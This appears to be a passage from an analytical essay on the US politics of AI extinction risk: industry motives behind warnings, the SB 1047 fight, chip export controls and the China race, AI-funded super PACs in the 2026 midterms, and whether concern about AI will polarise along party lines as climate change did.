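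ControlAI has since given up side issues. Its strategist says that the early campaigns had unclear results, and that in little more than a year of speaking directly about extinction the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom backed its campaign for binding regulation. Another critic counted only about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among these supporters, and looked up what five of them had said about AI. One had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or statements about deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and the effect of data centres on the climate. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that politicians who sign a statement about extinction may still prefer to talk to their voters about other issues.

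## How the concern becomes tied to industrial interests

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us". The Nation (2024) recalled the remark when California was considering a safety law that his company did not support. Because Altman sells the technology he warns about, listeners may start to think that warnings about extinction serve business interests.

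### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics say that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction because it brings publicity and makes their products seem powerful, which appeals to investors. They also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. If fear of extinction leads legislators to require expensive tests and audits, large companies can pay for them, but small competitors may not be able to.

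Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI escaping human control. They accuse technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman of "strategic opportunism", arguing that alarming claims about AI bring them attention, political power and venture capital. Musk has called AI "our biggest existential threat" since 2014 and advises the Future of Life Institute. He signed its 2023 pause letter the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI, which would have gained from a pause by its rivals.

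The connection to policy is weaker. Bareis and colleagues treat Musk's alliance with Donald Trump as perhaps the most striking case of extinction fears meeting political power, but the alliance did not lead to limits on AI. Texas Public Radio's *Big tech's big spending in politics* (2025) describes Trump's AI Action Plan as promoting deregulation, infrastructure and competitiveness while largely sidestepping safety. Bareis and colleagues also credit the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with helping to move extinction risk to the centre of American policymaking. However, Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate AI's risks as "propaganda", according to Transformer, and he has paid for a campaign against regulation.

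The publicity charge is hard to test because companies gain and lose investors for many reasons. The warnings seem to be poor advertising among voters. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, who thinks companies underestimated how much people despise AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The charge also doesn't explain warnings from scientists with no AI model to sell, and a warning that is good for business can still be true.

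### Who wanted SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is a better test of the charge of industry capture, because companies had to take a position on an actual rule. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety helped draft it. It proposed an oversight board, mandatory safety testing and legal liability for large AI companies. Bareis and colleagues call its framing "alarmist", quoting a passage about catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

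Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company publicly supported this bill, which the leading companies should have welcomed if they wanted rules that only they could meet. Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, Meta had "concerns", and IBM opposed it outright. All the major AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did, though a member doesn't necessarily share its group's view. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to ThePrint, while Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable for developing AI. In its *FLOOR ALERT* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that no amendment could fix the bill.

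Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill. The company had offered its support if the bill changed, and legislators adopted many of its amendments, which mostly weakened the original. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain. Anthropic did influence a bill that would regulate it. But capture in the critics' sense would mean using that influence to burden competitors, and these amendments made the bill easier for everyone to comply with.

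The bill also spared small companies. Ghaffary (2024) reported that Wiener defended it by saying it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on fine-tuning one (adapting it after its main training). The largest companies fought the bill, even though it could have given them an advantage over medium-sized ones. If compliance cost $5 million per model, for example, it would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion model.

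Some opponents of California's SB 1047 were not defending a business. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state assembly that amendments had left "substantial problems". The AI scientists Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. Elon Musk endorsed it although it would have covered his company xAI, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it that September.

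The dispute counts against the capture charge, but the companies' warnings may still have been self-interested. The broadcaster KQED reported that some prominent people in the industry who had raised safety concerns dismissed those concerns as science fiction once they faced a bill. A general warning costs a company very little and may impress investors, whereas a law that requires testing and imposes liability costs money. A company interested only in profit might therefore issue the warning and oppose the law.

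The companies have since diverged on regulation. By June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), Anthropic supported the stricter AI laws that California and New York had passed, while OpenAI wanted only federal regulation. OpenAI endorsed mandatory national rules that September. A single national law would be simpler to follow than many state laws, but it could be weaker than the ones it overrode. Judging a company's support for "regulation" therefore requires comparing the rule it wants with the rules it would otherwise face.

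Dario Amodei and the executives who endorsed his September essay may have commercial reasons to support a coordinated slowdown. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so Anthropic lost a little ground when it postponed its next model by six weeks. A slowdown required by law would hold back challengers too, and could keep today's leaders in front. But if AI is as dangerous as these executives say, safety also requires a coordinated slowdown, since a company that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue. Their support is therefore compatible with either motive.

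### When a warning recruits builders

Extinction warnings can also help create AI companies. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about how people might lose control of AI. Transformer says the book partly motivated OpenAI's founding the following year.

The founders' statements support a modest version of this claim. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The following February, Altman praised the book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public.

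Altman's email shows how a fear of AI can become a reason to build it. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to start a company if he also believes that its development is inevitable and trusts himself more than Google. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could supply the fear, but the founders' distrust of Google had another source. In January 2014, about six months before the book came out, Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI company in which Musk had invested. So OpenAI might well have existed without the book, though perhaps it would have described its purpose differently.

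The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. Richard Ngo observes in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that safety advocates helped found three leading AI companies. One of these is presumably Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they thought it was losing sight of safety. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

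Whether these founders made the danger worse depends on what would have happened without them. They brought more money and talent into the race, but they may also have been more careful than the people who would otherwise have led it. Both effects are hard to measure, and the founders have an obvious interest in saying they were more careful.

Warnings about AI probably do much less to attract investors than they once did. Birnbaum (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*, reported in June that a funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that OpenAI was preparing a share offering that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. Investors with that much money don't need politicians to tell them that AI is powerful. Warnings may still attract researchers who hope to make a company safer from the inside. Governments are a bigger worry, because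 a defence minister who hears that superintelligence could overpower any army may decide that his country must have it first.

### The race with China

American officials can accept much of what campaigners say about AI's power and still conclude that the country should build it faster. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". On this view, the worst outcome is that China wins, and any law that delays American companies makes that outcome more likely. Campaigners strengthen this argument when they make AI sound more powerful.

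Opponents of regulation often raise a version of this concern. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber asked for a veto partly because the bill might stifle American advances in a technology "foundational to America's economic growth". Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that critics argue stricter rules could "cede growth to China".

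Safety advocates and supporters of the race agree most easily on export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Training a leading model requires huge numbers of these chips, so the controls should slow Chinese developers. Amodei, among others, has argued for strict controls.

The safety case for chip export controls is that they give American companies more time to work on safety. If the leading American company is six months ahead of the leading Chinese one, it could stop for six months to do that work before losing its lead, and if the controls extended the lead to a year, it could stop for a year. Chips are also easier to count than ideas or software, so officials who learn to track them to enforce the controls may be better prepared to verify an international limit on AI.

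However, a longer lead reduces the danger only if the leading company uses it to slow down. If the American company continues at full speed, it will reach superintelligence as soon as it would have without the longer lead. The length of a safe pause also depends on the nearest competitor, which for an American company is often another American company. Chip controls don't affect the race between them. The controls would need to accompany domestic rules, but the goal of "beating China" gives officials a reason to reject those rules.

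The controls may also make those rules harder to pass. Officials justify the controls by describing AI as the technology that will decide which country leads the world, and a legislator who believes this will be reluctant to slow American companies for any reason. The controls give the Chinese government more reason to build its own chip industry and less reason to trust an American proposal for a joint pause. A campaigner who supports export controls to prevent extinction could therefore strengthen the argument for a race.

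Since 2022, national advantage and revenue seem to have mattered more than extinction risk in decisions about the export controls. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, sell some restricted chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. An official whose main concern was the spread of dangerous AI would have had little reason to make that trade. A researcher could test whether the controls make other limits easier or harder to pass by checking whether legislators who vote for the controls are more or less likely to support domestic safety rules than colleagues of the same party who vote against them.

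The China argument may have less influence on voters than on officials. After the November midterms, the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Politico that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But she was explaining a defeat after the fact, and most Americans had told pollsters in September that they wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Her account and the polling could both be right if people agree with the goal but do not base their votes on it, as seems to be the case with extinction risk.

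### Two networks of election money

People in the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation in the 2026 elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave about $100 million more. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

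The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | The Brockmans; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
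| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Other counts are lower, but the regulation side was not outspent on any of them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

Few voters could have learned about extinction from the advertisements. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI at all. Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* describes the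 same practice among groups funded by the cryptocurrency industry and by supporters of Israel. Such spending can put sympathetic people in office, but it does little to make a concern normal, because voters never hear about it.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* (Wright, 2026) describes an ad that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that supplies the federal immigration agency ICE. Bores replied that he had left the company over its work for ICE. He lost the primary after Leading the Future, which a Palantir co-founder helped launch, spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

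Leading the Future could claim to have punished Bores, a legislator, for regulating AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores lost even though the larger sum was spent on his behalf. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had reasons to say so after losing, but the attack did cause trouble for those behind it. OpenAI's employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million. He said that the committee had become a "distraction", according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

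Both networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The main exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She still lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The AI money may not have hurt Graham much, since Democrats did well across the country that night.

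The success rates in the table are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it, whereas Public First put nearly a quarter of its money into a single close race and lost. Spending on a candidate also doesn't guarantee the candidate's support. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. On the other side, Public First helped elect Wiener to Congress two years after Newsom vetoed his bill.

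Leading the Future may still give its donors what they want, which is mostly to prevent restrictive laws. A bill must pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, so they need only enough allies to block it at one of those stages. The group's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. To pass a bill, Public First's donors need those 60 votes and a majority in the House.

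### When safety money becomes the story

Opponents were using the funding of AI safety as an argument well before these elections. During the fight over SB 1047, Fortune (2024) noted that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety and that the center's head, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things", without having to discuss what the bill said. Y Combinator had its own lobbyist on the bill and a stake in OpenAI, so his side had at least as much money involved.

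The argument got stronger once Anthropic became a major funder. Birnbaum reports that in June 2026 Altman defended donors to the industry's campaigns by saying that competitors were using money to "gang up on us". On this account, a safety law is a way for one company to fight another, and legislators who support it are taking Anthropic's side. Public First Action is also a type of non-profit that need not name its donors, and the Los Angeles Times found that it had received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors. Andreessen has complained of "unaccountable dark money" behind warnings about AI. But Bot Mutiny reports an allegation that Leading the Future, part of his own network, hid spending by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

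Anthropic has tried to limit the problem by barring Public First's non-profit from spending its donation on elections. This helps less than it seems to, because a group that receives $20 million for education or lobbying can use other donations for campaigning instead. Safety groups could address the problem more firmly by refusing money from AI companies and publishing the names of their large donors. They would then have less to spend against a far richer industry, but they might not lose much by it, since the largest donations on either side seem to have achieved little in the midterms.

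OpenAI has a similar credibility problem. Brockman signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump in September while the group he had funded was supporting candidates who opposed restrictions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the donation was personal. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to counter Leading the Future, accuses industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks.

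Some politicians use the industry's warnings without vouching for its motives. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won re-election decisively in November, said, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He uses the executives' fear as evidence against them, so voters who distrust AI companies can be alarmed without having to trust them. This makes it harder to treat extinction warnings as advertising. It also casts the companies as villains, and most of the candidates who campaigned that way in 2026 were Democrats.

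## How the issue could split along party lines

Many Democrats campaigned against the AI industry before their party won the 2026 midterms. The victory may help a safety bill in 2027, but it may also lead Republican voters to see worrying about AI as a Democratic cause. Polarisation occurs when opinion sorts by party, so that a person's party predicts their view. Political scientists have studied how this happened with climate change, another danger that most people can't check for themselves and whose remedies would cost a powerful industry money.

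### How voters take cues from party leaders

Most people have little time to study an unfamiliar policy, so they look at who supports it. Such a signal from a politician or other leader is called an elite cue. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes these shortcuts as especially common on climate change, where most voters cannot assess the science, and warns that the cues are often unreliable. McConnell, who studied rural Americans' views on climate policy, notes that voters use cues from both their own side and the other.

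Suppose a well-known Democratic senator demands a ban on superintelligence. Among voters who have never thought about the subject, a Democrat may conclude that the ban is probably sensible, while a Republican who has disagreed with the senator for years about taxes and health care may conclude the opposite. Both are making reasonable use of the little they know, but neither has learned anything about AI. Conservative broadcasters then have an audience for attacks on the ban, and a Republican politician who privately likes the ban has to worry about a primary challenger. If that politician keeps quiet, Republican voters hear even fewer reasons to support it.

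Party cues sway opinion more on some subjects than on others. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. How much political news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views about evolution, which they presumably got from church or family. Extinction from AI looks more like climate change in this respect, since few people grew up with a firm view of it. But people have their own experience of AI, and a Republican who has lost work to a chatbot may not be reassured by a party leader.

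### What happened to climate change

American politicians did not always divide by party over climate change. John McCain, the Republican presidential nominee in 2008, supported a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) investigated why Republican voters had become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They also used software to analyse news coverage over the same years, including statements by each party's leaders.

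What Democratic leaders said was the most consistent predictor of climate scepticism, including among Republicans, according to a passage quoted by ZME Science (2020). Scepticism rose after Democrats spoke up more for climate science. Big Think reports that changes in public opinion did not predict changes in what leaders said, so Democratic leaders do not seem to have been reacting to the public.

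This order of events doesn't rule out a third cause. Democratic leaders had most reason to talk about the climate when a major bill was pending, for example, which was also when energy companies had most reason to pay for attacks on the science. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment, in which about 3,000 Americans read a statement about the scientific consensus with a cue from either a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported their conclusion, at least for some respondents. But the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the experiment was much simpler than years of competing messages. Big Think also mentions earlier research that found Democratic voters reacting similarly to Republican leaders before the Iraq War.

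A more familiar explanation for Republican scepticism about climate change is that fossil fuel companies paid to create it. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre in California, argues that Republicans were also sceptical partly because they mostly heard about the danger from politicians they already opposed. Both explanations can be true, since a paid campaign against a policy is easier to run when the audience already dislikes the policy's best-known supporters.

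Researchers were able to watch opinion on the Green New Deal polarise almost from the beginning. In December 2018 the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication described the plan to registered voters without mentioning a party, and 81 per cent supported it, including 92 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans (MPR News' *Climate wind shift?* (2018)). About 82 per cent had never heard the name, according to Grist. DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) reported that the Yale researchers expected Republican support to fall once voters learned that Democrats were championing the plan.

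Four months later, Republican support for the Green New Deal had fallen. *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) found that Republicans had become much more familiar with the plan and much more opposed to it, especially those who had heard "a lot" about it. Democrats' views had hardly changed. Gizmodo reports that 96 per cent of liberal Democrats, 88 per cent of moderate Democrats and 64 per cent of moderate Republicans supported the plan in the April survey, and that support had fallen more sharply among conservative Republicans. A journal article, *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson and colleagues, 2019), linked the Republican decline to conservative media and to growing familiarity with the plan.

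Some Republicans may have changed their minds because they learned more about the plan itself. The December description covered clean electricity, better infrastructure and job training, and by April critics had publicised enormous cost estimates. But Democrats could hear about the cost too, and their support held, so the cost alone cannot explain the split.

Two of the Green New Deal's leading sponsors, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey, now campaign on AI. Ocasio-Cortez joined Bernie Sanders in proposing a moratorium on data centres. After the midterms Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to "plant new forests", according to Miller and colleagues. Republicans who remember the Green New Deal may react to the sponsors' names before they hear anything about AI.

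### Whether advocates should stay neutral

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have drawn at least four lessons from such cases. Some think advocates should avoid taking sides. Their argument draws on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who described two ways American government handles an issue. Sometimes a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups deals with it quietly, and policy changes in small steps. At other times the parties fight over it, and policy can change sharply in either direction.

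Gun control became a partisan issue over time. Officials mostly treated it as a matter of crime prevention until 1977, when members who wanted to defend gun rights took control of the National Rifle Association at its meeting in Cincinnati. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others have expanded background checks. Supporters of neutrality fear that one party could make opposition to AI safety part of its identity in the same way.

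They recommend using technical language, holding events with speakers from both parties, and keeping some distance from AI ethics, a field concerned with harms such as biased software that many Americans associate with the left. They also want AI companies to report incidents to a confidential shared database, so that experts advising different politicians would work from the same facts. Their model is the protection of the ozone layer, where measurements made the damage hard to deny and industry helped find a solution. If they are right, AI risk should stay bipartisan as long as advocates follow this advice.

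Some agreement survives polarisation. Most people in both parties, for example, want to keep guns away from anyone under a restraining order for domestic violence. The harm polarisation would do therefore depends on how much regulation is necessary. If testing and incident reports are enough to prevent a catastrophe, a divided Congress might still agree on them, but agreeing on a ban on superintelligence would be much harder.

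*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that advocates who ask governments to license companies and sign treaties can't stay out of politics, but should engage only in the politics their goal requires. It describes an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, warns Congress, and then posts constantly about zoning reform. Her audience would reasonably wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay asks safety organisations to endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI, and asks prominent advocates to keep their other opinions to themselves. It also recommends cultivating champions in both parties, because industries that feel threatened will try to push the issue towards one side. Groups that follow these rules should keep their access to both parties even when others fight over AI.

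The essay blames the polarisation of climate change partly on activists who took up every other left-wing cause. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that staying out of those causes might not have helped much, because voters were reacting to politicians, and advocates can't control what politicians say.

One reader of the essay thought avoiding the left had been a mistake. The reader argued that if people worried about AI had joined the left, they would have been warier of commercial motives and would have opposed the AI companies instead of working for them. Someone replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam that doesn't work, which is hard to reconcile with a warning that it may soon overpower humanity.

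A more pessimistic view is that AI will become a partisan issue as it becomes more prominent, whatever advocates do, because American politics has only two major parties and primary elections reward loyalty to them. People who believe this want to delay public attention to AI and pass modest bills quietly in the meantime. Some commentators use the name "Secret Congress" for laws that members of both parties agree on while few voters are watching.

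Advocates don't have enough control over the news to delay public attention to AI. In a conversation published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to change how much AI matters to the public. The attack on Hugging Face put AI in the headlines in the summer of 2026 without any help from campaigners. Advocates can still work quietly before such an event, but they can't control how much time they will have.

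In the 2019 debate over Andrew Yang, one participant argued that partisanship would not be so bad. A party that adopts a cause brings it votes, staff and money. With a majority, the party can pass major laws. Without one, it can still make small changes through the bureaucracy, while philanthropists continue the work outside government. He thought a bipartisan idea was more agreeable but also more likely to be ignored. If he is right, more legislation should pass when a sympathetic party wins, even if the other party becomes hostile.

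American climate law shows both the strength and the weakness of his argument. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, with no Republican votes. In July 2025 Republicans cut back many of its clean-energy subsidies with no Democratic votes. The law was still useful in those three years, because wind farms built with subsidies keep running after the subsidies end. A three-year ban on superintelligence would have less lasting benefit. It would give researchers more time to work on safety, but companies could resume development as soon as it ended.

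Some partisan laws survive a change of government. Republicans failed to repeal President Obama's health care law in 2017, partly because millions of people would have lost their insurance. A ban on superintelligence would have fewer obvious beneficiaries to defend it, since nobody could point to a catastrophe it had prevented.

### The 99–1 vote

The most lopsided Senate vote on AI came during that fight over clean-energy subsidies. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz took up the moratorium in the Senate and linked it to federal broadband funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

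Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and led the effort to remove the moratorium. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and several Republican governors also campaigned against the moratorium. The vote is good evidence that Republicans do not automatically side with the AI industry.

The Senate vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws is poor evidence of concern about extinction. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and to keep a Tennessee law that stops companies from using AI to imitate musicians' voices without permission. The governors wanted to keep their powers. The margin also exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz, who supported the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

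A senator who wanted state laws on deepfakes and a senator who wanted state laws on catastrophic risk could both vote against the moratorium without supporting each other's laws. Despite the vote, Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### What party leaders said in 2026

By September 2026, leading figures in the two parties had moved further apart. Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, was calling for a ban on superintelligence. According to The Blaze, Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the AI race. Someone in the discussion of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* pointed out that Trump had called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024.

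The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warnings from Anthropic's researchers as well-crafted tweets expressing fear of data centres and change (The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026)). Michael was hardly neutral, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and his department was moving its classified work to other companies.

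Other Republicans took the warnings more seriously. The Korea Daily, citing Reuters, reported that Cruz was drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In the House, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had joined Ted Lieu in proposing the "kill switch" bill, though he also wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Republicans who looked to their party for guidance that month could therefore find support for either view. If Cruz and others keep speaking, they may offset some of the hostility that Democratic warnings provoke, but none of them has an audience as large as Trump's.

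Some of the Democrats who called for action after Jacob Coxon's resignation used the issue against Republicans. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed" of doing nothing for four years. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said that even the industry wanted regulation but that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, didn't care. Such remarks are normal eight weeks before an election, but they also resemble the cues Merkley and Stecula studied, in which Republicans hear about a danger from Democrats.

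### Whether voters have divided too

Leaders can disagree for some time before their voters do. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs online studies of psychology and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

In YouGov's polling, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Conservatives went from being slightly more worried than liberals to being 17 points less worried. YouGov grouped people here by ideology, which overlaps with party but isn't the same thing.

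Here liberals moved and conservatives hardly did, the reverse of what happened with the Green New Deal. These figures therefore show no clear sign that conservatives have reacted against Democratic warnings. Such a reaction is still possible, because the AI incidents of 2026 may have made conservatives more worried while Trump's dismissals made them less so, leaving their overall concern unchanged.

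The gap between the parties also depends on the question asked. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found one of the widest gaps on whether AI's risks are very serious. The table compares this result with other polls from 2026. Politico's poll grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, and its first row combines everyone who saw at least a moderate risk.

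| Poll | View | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that some technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Fox News, May | Protecting the public interest should come first | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Politico, September | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
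| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, autumn | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

Because the questions differ, the table isn't evidence that the gap grew from spring to autumn. It suggests that the parties differ less over whether AI might be dangerous than over how serious or urgent the danger is. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning site, and the conservative Blaze both emphasised how little the parties differed in Politico's poll. They were partly right, since 17 per cent of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but more people on the left chose "significant risk".

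AI regulation in general remains popular across party lines. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government did too little to regulate AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 86 per cent of Americans said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent disagreed. Assuming about three in ten adults are Republicans, most Republicans did not oppose the requirement, even if every opponent was a Republican.

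Voters disagreed more about foreign policy. In the May survey by Fox News, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This split is a serious problem for anyone who thinks only an international agreement can stop superintelligence. It also fits a prediction by a reader of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, who expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists rather than simply right from left.

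Before the midterms neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In March, The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which 33 per cent of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI and another 24 per cent saw little difference between them. Fox News found in April that 51 per cent expected Democrats to handle AI better and 46 per cent expected Republicans to, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. The October poll described in the Los Angeles Times again found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. Voters apparently did not yet see AI as one party's issue, even though many more Democratic than Republican politicians were calling for action.

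Support on the right could fall quickly, as it did for the Green New Deal. In Politico's poll, 44 per cent of people on the right supported a pause, well below the 64 per cent of Republicans who first supported the Green New Deal. Pollsters could test the effect of sponsors by asking about the same ban on superintelligence with no sponsor, with Sanders, with a Republican such as Josh Hawley, and with both. If Republican support fell sharply when Sanders was named alone and recovered when Hawley was added, advocates would know that finding a Republican sponsor mattered more than improving the wording.

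### What AI had to do with the midterms

Democrats won the Senate on 3 November by taking Republican seats in Texas, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, North Carolina and South Carolina, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026). They also won the House. CityNews attributed the result to frustration with high prices, the war in Iran and concerns about corruption. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) drew on a survey of voters in all 50 states and reported that most seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

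AI played a smaller part. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, elected senator in Ohio, both campaigned on unease about data centres.

Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a recent Gallup poll, AI and data centres ranked tenth of 11 issues. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, so it has a reason to play down the issue, but it also reports figures suggesting that the issue mattered to voters. In exit polls, 55 per cent of voters in Ohio and 57 per cent in Texas called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and these voters were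 more likely than others to choose the Democrat. Many voters considered the issue important but ranked it below most others, as they do with extinction risk.

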